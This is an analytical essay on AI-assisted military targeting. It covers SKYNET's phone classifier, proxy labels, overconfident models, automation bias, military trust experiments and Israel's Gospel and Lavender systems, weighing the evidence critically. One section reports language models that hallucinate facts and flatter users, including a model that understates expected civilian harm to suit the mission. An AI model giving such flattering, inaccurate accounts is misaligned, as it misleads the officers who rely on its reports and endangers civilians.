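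The NSA got a better result by looking mainly at the highest scores. Six of the top 100 phones were already under surveillance, whereas a random 100 would have included 0.13 on average. This 46-fold improvement could help the NSA decide which phones to examine next. But the other 94 might belong to undiscovered couriers or to people with no connection to al-Qaeda. The six show only that the classifier picked out phones whose users were already suspected, and those suspicions may have been wrong.

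The error rates rest on very little data. In a test on 100,000 random phones, 0.008 per cent is eight phones, and half of seven couriers is three or four. One courier with different habits could have changed the result considerably. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the classifier. Another critic, quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, thought the random forest was a good method but that the training data was unrepresentative and the testing inadequate.

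The claim in Privacy International's headline goes further than the slides, which describe an unfinished experiment and do not connect any score with a strike. As Popular Science cautioned, the public does not know whether the NSA later refined the system or dropped it.

People neglect base rates too. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, analysts who had been warned about a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, followed one for eight hours with several drones. The effort required limited how many drivers could come under suspicion this way. A classifier can apply an equally weak clue to 55 million phones at once, but its designers can calculate the expected number of false positives before anyone uses it, which nobody can do for an analyst's hunch.

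### Phone habits in place of membership

Developers need examples of known members to train a classifier that identifies members of an armed group. Reliable examples are scarce, so developers may use a proxy, a measurable trait that tends to accompany membership, such as phone habits or contacts. The classifier then flags people who fit the proxy, whether or not they belong to the group.

The NSA found that militants' couriers travelled more often than typical phone users in Pakistan. The highest-scoring phone that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist. The NSA's slide also labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, without giving any evidence. A reporter who covers militants may visit the same towns as their couriers, so travel records alone could not distinguish between them.

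The phones that the NSA added later had even weaker labels. Its analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the phone numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A report can contain the word even if the phone's owner isn't a courier. Selecting phones by their travel also made the classifier more likely to learn to find travellers. The rate of false alarms fell sharply after this change, but a measure based on how high the known couriers ranked became slightly worse.

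Ordinary testing can miss this fault because the test examples usually carry the same kind of label as the training examples. Suppose only 60 of every 100 people labelled as fighters are fighters. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly will score 100 per cent in the test and still be wrong about 40 of every 100 people it flags. Testing reveals these errors only if somebody also investigates a sample of those people by other means.

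Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a member of a United Nations advisory body on AI, describes how such errors could harm civilians. A system might link a person to a commander because the two went to the same school. It might treat all civilian men as combatants because of a bias in its data, or treat every ambulance as a military objective after fighters misused one. These cases are hypothetical, but the NSA's slides make the first kind plausible.

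Labels can also be wrong for mundane reasons. The Maven team first asked volunteers from the armed services to label its images, and Manson says their work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces models for Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Human analysts use proxies all the time. The drone crew over Uruzgan used one when they treated adolescents in the convoy as possible fighters. An analyst's proxies may never be written down and can change from day to day. Engineers with access to a model can test its proxies directly, for example by changing a phone's travel record and seeing how much the score changes. But an analyst can ask why somebody travels so much, and disregard the travel if he turns out to be a journalist.

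### Ninety per cent confident and mostly wrong

A model's confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often it is right, so about nine in ten detections scored at 90 per cent should be correct. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. Daniel Simpson, the general who disclosed the result to Defense One, called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data.

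Part of the reason is the way many classifiers calculate confidence. The model gives each possible label a raw score, and a formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For one image, the raw scores might be 4 for a truck, 1 for a missile launcher and 0 for a tank. The usual formula raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. That gives 94 per cent for the truck, 5 per cent for the launcher and 2 per cent for the tank, with rounding. If the image shows a greenhouse, which is not among the labels, the model still divides 100 per cent among the three vehicles.

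Engineers can correct the confidence scores by comparing them with known outcomes. If detections marked 90 per cent prove right only 60 per cent of the time, the software can display 60 instead. But that correction may fail when conditions change, as the detections do. Known outcomes are also scarce in a war, because nobody can easily visit the site to see what the object was.

Software can also assign too much confidence to a detection by counting the same evidence repeatedly. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Manson about the early trials in Somalia, where detections flickered on and off because the model assessed each video frame separately. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that looks like a weapon in one will probably look like a weapon in the next.

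A model can become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. For example, a program might start with a 10 per cent chance that a man is armed and raise it to 18 per cent when one frame seems to show a weapon. If it counts ten frames of the same shadow as ten separate pieces of evidence, it will report more than 99 per cent, although the right answer is still close to 18. Careful designers allow for this, but doing so is harder when the same evidence reaches the system by different routes, such as an intercepted call and a written report that summarises it.

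American analysts made the same mistake with Curveball's reports, and the racing handicappers in Heuer's book became more confident without becoming more accurate. Human confidence is harder to check than a model's, because few organisations record how often an analyst's "high confidence" is justified. Engineers can compare a model's scores with thousands of outcomes, if somebody collects the outcomes.

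### Language models that invent and agree

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a continuation that its training has made likely. A false date or grid reference can be as likely as a true one because both have the same form. If the folder on a building does not give the date of its last review, a model summarising it may supply one anyway, an error engineers call hallucination.

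Language models also tend to agree with the person asking. Developers adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that support what they already think. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model that plays down the expected harm to civilians because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They also cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading models strongly tended to recommend escalation when time was short.

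The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. If an officer asks for evidence that the army still uses a warehouse, the model may write a summary about guards and deliveries. If a colleague asks for evidence that the army has left, the model may use the same documents to write about a new sign and an empty yard. Each summary could mislead its reader by leaving out the other evidence, even if every sentence in it is true.

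Public accounts of Maven give accuracy figures for its image models but none for its language models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have observed these faults in experiments with leading models, and that the faults could plausibly affect military systems. This does not show how often the faults reach an officer. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a low error rate on general questions would not prove a low one on classified reports full of abbreviations, old place names and contradictory sources.

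An officer can easily spot an invented date, because the software can link each statement in a summary to its source document and the date will have none. A missing fact is much harder to notice. If the summary leaves out the only report that mentions a clinic, every link in it will still lead to a genuine document. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses another safeguard, having the model check its own answer before showing it. This may catch slips, but a model that misread a report the first time may well misread it again.

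Human sources and analysts also invent and flatter. Curveball made up a detailed story, and a CIA memorandum listed the reasons to believe him while playing down the doubts. An investigator could eventually question Curveball in person about the wall across the road. But if an officer asks a language model why it reached a conclusion, it generates an explanation that may not describe how it produced the first answer. The officer can, however, ask the same question in ten different ways within a minute and compare the answers. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all ten answers come from the same model.

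### Where the models do better

Models perform best at tasks that require constant attention. Before Maven, Manson says, a team of five could stare at drone video all day and still miss a lot. During an early American raid in Somalia, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. *Point, click, destroy* describes another case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

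The shepherd is a single case, and the account does not include the number of false detections in the same video. Maven's software marked trees as people in Afghanistan in 2018, and a model that wrongly marks many objects as people can also find a real person quickly. If the crew responds to a possible person by holding fire and looking again, a false alarm usually delays them by a few seconds, but someone can die if a false detection of a fighter leads to a strike. The same model may therefore be useful for warning that civilians are present and dangerous for nominating targets.

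A member of the Maven team argued on LinkedIn that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if opposition at Google had not delayed the project. Kraus, who reports the claim, writes that Maven played no part in the strike. A detection model might well have marked the child who appeared in the video about two minutes before the launch, and a warning then could have stopped the attack. It would have helped much less in the eight hours before that, because the analysts had correctly seen a car, several men and some containers but were wrong about what the containers held.

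## Do people trust the machine too much?

In 1988 an American crew acted against correct information from its automated air-defence system, and in 2003 American crews went along with a system that was wrong. The 2003 mistake is an example of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People can do this by acting on wrong advice, or by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The reverse is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. An officer who reviews a targeting model's output has to avoid both, usually without knowing whether the model is right.

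### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

The USS Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, a US Navy system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles against them. In July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence reports had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

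It is less clear that the crew distrusted the system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, and write that the crew rejected the correct output. The 2024 study says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If sailors who expected an attack misread the display, their error resembles that of the drone crew over Uruzgan, who interpreted what they saw to match their expectations. More trust in Aegis would not have helped in that case, because the sailors already believed it was showing them a descending fighter.

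The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system that works much like Aegis. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed three people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and found a series of human and machine failures. Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default, because a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

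In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the wrong identification before the launch. The crews had not learned to question what they were approving. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in practice fully automatic.

The Navy had organised its crews differently. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft and can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to argue that an organisation's rules and training can make its people more or less inclined to trust the machine. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on a handful of accidents, and the crews faced different threats. Accidents also cannot show how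 often crews wrongly trust or wrongly overrule the machine, because nobody investigates the times when a crew trusted a correct display or overruled a wrong one. Experiments can measure this, because the researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong.

### Taking advice about an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten more aircraft with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the picture hidden.

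After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst, described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right. In some rounds, participants got no advice.

Reliance on the AI depended on how much people already knew about the technology. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little more relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. However, the survey may have included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

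In May 2025, the same researchers gave the 2026 study's task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians, by either set of figures the paper gives. The rates were 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in its tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text.

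| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice from a "tested" adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

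Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch if the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, or trust that matches how reliable the adviser is. It was sensible for the cadets to give weight to testing, but the advice was right or wrong at random, so the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. An officer is in a similar position if a contractor tells him that a targeting system has passed extensive tests and he can't see the results.

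The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, but they were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept help. A clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. They estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

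The adjustment cannot remove every difference between the groups. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets answered three years later, after ChatGPT and similar tools had spread. People's readiness to take a computer's advice may well have changed in that time, although, as the researchers argue, recognising an aircraft does not depend on the year. West Point's training may explain the cadets' caution, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove this.

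The paper's counts raise doubt about its conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The last row of the table seems to show that both groups rejected good advice very often. The paper describes looking for advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, almost all of the roughly 524 easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

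If so, most of the 229 supposed rejections may have been agreement. The advice was right in roughly 258 of the 516 rounds. If the cadets did as well in these rounds as they did in practice, they had already chosen the right answer in about 199 of them. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot fully separate cadets' distrust of the system from confidence in their own answers. Its finding that cadets seldom followed wrong advice is better supported, though it rests on only 20 rounds in which they followed it.

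### Deferring to a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their first experiment put 135 participants through a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which one it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

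The robot agreed or disagreed with participants at random, but they did not know this. It told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They never learned whether they had been right. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 per cent. These results did not depend on whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

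Participants did not defer blindly. They were more likely to keep an answer if it was right or if they felt sure of it. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. They were less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the imaginary deaths seriously.

Whether this was too much trust depends on what a participant could reasonably have assumed about the robot. Suppose someone who is right 72 per cent of the time disagrees with an independent adviser who is equally good. Each has an even chance of being right, so changing the answer half the time does not reduce accuracy. If the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, the participant's own answer has only a 39 per cent chance of being correct, so switching is better. Holbrook and colleagues show that people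 give a lot of weight to a machine of unknown quality. Their experiment is weaker evidence that people would ignore signs of a bad machine, because participants received no feedback that could have shown the robot was unreliable. They also state that they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets.

### When the machine recommends a strike

The largest of the military experiments points towards aversion to AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military has used for targeting. In the main comparison, participants judged intelligence about a target that came either from an AI or from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The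 Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient.

Participants in one study did not trust the machine too much. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was particularly marked when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but giving participants more detailed information eliminated it. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, adds that explanations of the AI's output led participants to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

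These results count against the idea that soldiers automatically find a computer more convincing than a colleague. They are weaker evidence on whether soldiers review targets carefully, because they compare responses to two sources and don't measure whether the decisions were correct. Suppose only half of each source's recommendations deserve approval, and officers approve 90 per cent of the human analysts' recommendations and 80 per cent of the AI's. The officers trust the AI less than they trust the analysts, but they still approve far too many of its targets.

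A detailed explanation can help overcome someone's reluctance to accept a correct recommendation, but it can also make a wrong one more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that both simplistic explanations and mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research found that designs work best when they make people verify the output independently.

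Australian researchers found neither deference to the machine nor any benefit from it. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 short film clips, a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the trainee could click to shoot. The orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

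Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. The task was hard enough for labels to help. In one set of clips, trainees were much less likely to make the right decision about a person with a camera than about a person with a rifle, but correct labels did not noticeably reduce these errors. Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees beforehand that the labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

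### Why the results differ

Much of the difference is probably due to how much people could see for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the person holding the rifle or the camera, so they had little need for a label. Participants in the robot experiment had only a fading memory of a symbol, and they deferred most. An officer reviewing a building in a target database may be more like the robot participants, since overhead images seldom show for certain what a building is used for.

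Time pressure is a common explanation for deference, with the Patriot crews as the usual example, because a person with a few seconds cannot check much. But participants in the robot experiment could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and they still deferred more than the cadets classifying aircraft, who had 7 or 10 seconds and seldom followed wrong advice. The two groups differed in other ways, so time may still matter, but the comparison suggests that extra time is of little use to a reviewer who has no further evidence to examine.

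The stakes also matter, as does whose life is at risk. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the AI when many civilians might die. The crew of the Vincennes feared for their own lives, and holding fire seemed more dangerous than shooting. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an earlier study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding. None of the laboratory tasks put participants in danger, so their results may not apply to a crew that thinks a missile is coming.

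Different kinds of expertise may have different effects. Skill at the task lets a person check the machine's answer against their own judgment. General knowledge of AI may at first make people overconfident, as Horowitz and Kahn found. The Patriot crews knew their equipment and had practised with it, but their drills had not prepared them for its failures. Compared with the civilians, West Point cadets were more excited about AI, more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. That combination may protect them better than enthusiasm or suspicion alone, although the study did not test this directly.

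### A twelve-minute survey and months of use

Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey, but an officer may work with the same system every day for a year. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) came closer to those conditions by having 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser on simulated command tasks, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The cadets then faced an imaginary wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians, which would result in the fewest total deaths.

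Of the cadets with a robot adviser, 49 per cent moved towards that option, as did 48 per cent of those with a human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had moved changed their answer again. Familiarity had therefore made the robot neither more nor less persuasive than a human colleague. But the dilemma had no correct answer, so changing their minds was not necessarily an error. Tossell and colleagues also did not give the cadets the same test at the start of the three months, which would have shown whether their trust had grown.

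Other evidence suggests that routine use makes people less watchful, especially if the system is accurate. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In a civilian example, Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tested its driver-assistance system in 2016. He wrote in an e-mail that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while busy with messages and calls, although he knew he was not supposed to use it that way.

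In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was wrong or at odds with the participant about half the time, so participants often had a reason to think again. A useful targeting system would be wrong much less often. Suppose it is right 99 times in 100 and an officer reviews 20 recommendations a day. On about four days in five, he will have no error to find. After some months, he could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time and would then be likely to approve the next wrong recommendation, a problem that a short experiment with unreliable advice can't reveal.

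These experiments also leave out half of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect only people who followed wrong advice, not people who failed to act because the machine gave no alert. In targeting, for example, an officer with no recommendation to reject might fail to look for civilians because the software has marked none, or assume that a record is current because no warning appears beside it.

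### Do officers rubber-stamp the output?

Many legal scholars fear that human approval will become a formality. Dorsey and Bo argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort oversight and accountability. Dobos and colleagues also describe what psychologists call moral buffering, where people may find it easier to approve a killing if they can share the blame with a machine. The Patriot incidents, the robot experiment and press reports of very short reviews in Gaza support these concerns.

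Shereshevsky objects that scholars often claim people trust machines too much without giving evidence, and repeat the claim until it sounds like established fact. He says they overlook research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He does not claim that officers are generally too sceptical. He describes *Black Box Warfare* as a single study with clear limitations, and wants more research into the conditions that lead people to rely on machines too much or too little.

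The evidence favours Shereshevsky on how people respond when they first encounter a system. The Israeli, West Point and Australian studies all tested serving or future military personnel, and none found that they generally deferred to AI. The scholars' fear is still plausible for routine use, which the experiments hardly address. Even officers with no bias towards the machine might rubber-stamp its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The Army's guidance for Patriot came close to this, and crews that followed it were obeying orders, whatever they thought of the machine.

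High approval rates don't settle the dispute either. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are right, and an officer approves 90. If he rejects the ten wrong ones, the review works perfectly. If he rejects ten at random, he approves nine of the ten wrong targets on average. The approval rate is the same in both cases, and he may spend the same time on each target. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to find out what was at the places the officer approved and those he rejected.

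## What happens when targets are produced faster than they can be checked?

Software can propose targets much faster than people can examine them. Even an officer who gives the software's recommendations the right weight needs time to examine each target. This difference in speed affects how many wrong targets reach the list and how many of them anyone notices.

### How volume multiplies errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army draws 1,000 targets a day from a database in which 2 per cent of the records are wrong. It will produce 20 wrong targets a day. Even a short review of every target would need a large staff. Twenty reviewers working day and night without pause would have just under 29 minutes for each target, and keeping those twenty desks occupied would take sixty people on eight-hour shifts.

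Better software reduces the number of wrong targets only if the error rate falls faster than the volume rises. The twenty reviewers are the same throughout the table.

| Targets a day | Error rate | Wrong targets a day | Time to review each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 29 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 3 minutes |

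If an army goes from 100 targets a day to 1,000 and halves its error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the number of wrong targets rises from 2 a day to 10. Its officers can truthfully call the new system twice as accurate, even though it produces five times as many wrong targets. To stay at 2 a day, they would have to cut the error rate to 0.2 per cent.

This assumes that the army attacks everything on the list. If it used the better software to choose 100 targets a day, as before, it would make one mistake a day instead of two. The harm therefore depends on both the software's accuracy and what commanders do with the extra targets.

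If a proper check takes an hour, twenty reviewers on duty around the clock can complete 480 a day, leaving 520 of each day's 1,000 new targets unchecked. After a week, 3,640 targets are waiting, and a new one will wait more than seven days while its record gets older. The army could keep 42 reviewers on duty around the clock, hold back the surplus, or check only the riskiest cases. It could also shorten the checks, which is probably the easiest choice in wartime, because an unchecked wrong target looks the same on a list as a correct one.

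### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, quotes a 2021 book by the commander of the Israeli army's Unit 8200. The book, published two years before the war in Gaza, proposed a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets in the heat of a war, and described a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them.

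The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, reports that it can generate targets almost automatically. Israeli aircraft struck ordinary military objects, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and what the army calls "power targets", such as tower blocks, universities and banks. Three sources said that the army attacked power targets so that civilians would put pressure on Hamas.

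OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the Israeli military credits the Gospel with finding enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. In June 2024, the military said that the system directs analysts to objects that may be linked to armed groups, and that the analysts must then investigate independently and get an officer's approval.

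The best-known figure for the Gospel's speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day. Kochavi was talking about the fighting of May 2021, and *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that his figures describe proposed targets, not strikes. He also compared a whole year with a single day of war, so the often-repeated 730-fold increase would be right only if the machine had kept up that rate all year.

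Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The best technical evidence is a February 2023 presentation, found by Human Rights Watch (2024), in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

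The tool in the presentation starts with people the military already suspects of being militants. It treats everyone else as unlabelled and searches for those whose data resemble the suspects' data. Officers reportedly then set the score above which a person can become a target, so the length of the target list depends on their choice. The method suits cases where nobody has a reliable list of civilians, but its errors are hard to measure because the people it flags have no label to check the result against.

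Nobody outside the military knows exactly which data Lavender uses. The Unit 8200 commander's book mentions signs such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. War makes these signs less informative. By UN figures, the fighting displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza within weeks. Displaced people move repeatedly and borrow relatives' phones. If the score still counted such changes, more civilians would cross the same threshold. Fortune also relays a claim that data on civil defence workers, who do rescue work, went into the system.

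"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when they reach a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works. A phone's location does not reliably show where its owner is, especially when people are swapping handsets. Even when the tool works as intended, it can increase civilian deaths. According to Abraham, the army attacked suspects at home, usually at night with their families present, because it found them more easily there.

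### The officers' accounts and the army's denial

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to choose people to kill. They said that in the first weeks Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that officers could adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them, even though the army knew that about one identification in ten was wrong.

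Ynetnews, citing the Guardian, reports that this error figure came from a random sample of Lavender's predictions and that the result led the army to approve the system for wide use. If the figure holds for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. But a sample gives only a range. If analysts had checked 200 people and found 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 6 and 14 per cent, or about 2,200 to 5,200 people. The rate would also change whenever officers moved the threshold. If the analysts confirmed the predictions using the same surveillance data Lavender had used, they could have missed many of its mistakes.

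One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man. This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian such as a teacher or taxi driver. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes an officer who gave the same figure and said he handled dozens of targets a day.

Sixty reviews of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. Officers may have had other work on each target, but on these figures volume alone does not explain such short reviews. The officers said the reviews were short because the army did not require more. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that before the war, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign it off. After 7 October, one source said, commanders shouted at officers to bring more targets.

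Two of the six officers said early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. For a strike on a senior commander, the limit could exceed 100. Three said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants marked by Lavender, to save more expensive weapons. One said the army therefore would not attack a junior militant in a high-rise, but might bomb a low building and kill the militant and everyone else inside.

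Such a limit protects civilians only if the forecast of deaths is accurate. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website that appeared to come from systems for tracking civilians and predicting harm to them. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. The military also estimated how many people remained in each of 620 blocks from the phones connected to cell towers, when Gaza had almost no electricity to charge them. In a hypothetical block where 100 people normally have 40 working phones, if only 10 phones still have power, software that ignores the power cut will count 25 people.

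Most strikes must have killed far fewer people than these limits allowed. According to UN data, 11,078 Palestinians had been killed by 11 November 2023. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by the day before, which gives an average of about 0.7 recorded deaths per target. That average includes many places that were probably empty and leaves out bodies still under the rubble. It also doesn't show how deadly the worst strikes were, since at least 312 families had lost ten or more members.

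The military rejected the central claims. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently and commanders to weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) contrasts this response with critics' description of Lavender as a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine".

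Much of the military's statement concerns what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts can be true if commanders let practice drift from the rules. They conflict more directly over whether the military used a tool to predict who was linked to militants. Unit 8200's head of AI had publicly described a tool that rates people by their likely links to militants, fourteen months before the military denied using one. The denial could be literally true if the military regards a score as a lead for analysts, but it would still not show how much the analysts added beyond the score.

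### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Many news organisations reported the claims about Lavender, but most relied on the same six people, whose accounts +972 Magazine and Local Call also shared with the Guardian. This repetition can look like confirmation, as with Curveball's reports. Six officers with direct experience are still much better evidence than one, and their accounts broadly agree. But they chose to talk to journalists who were critical of the war, and nobody outside the army can tell how typical their units were.

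Human Rights Watch provides some independent support through the presentation, the website data and its confirmation of the location-tracking tool. But it could not document where or when the military used any of these tools, or how far analysts combined them with other intelligence. RUSI, a British defence institute, similarly concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. On the available evidence, it considers that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

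Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that Israel scores people by machine and tracks suspects to their homes, but they do not know how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked or how many of those were civilians. They also cannot tell which deaths resulted from a wrong identification and which a commander foresaw and accepted when striking a real militant. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 people killed, but its total does not separate these causes.

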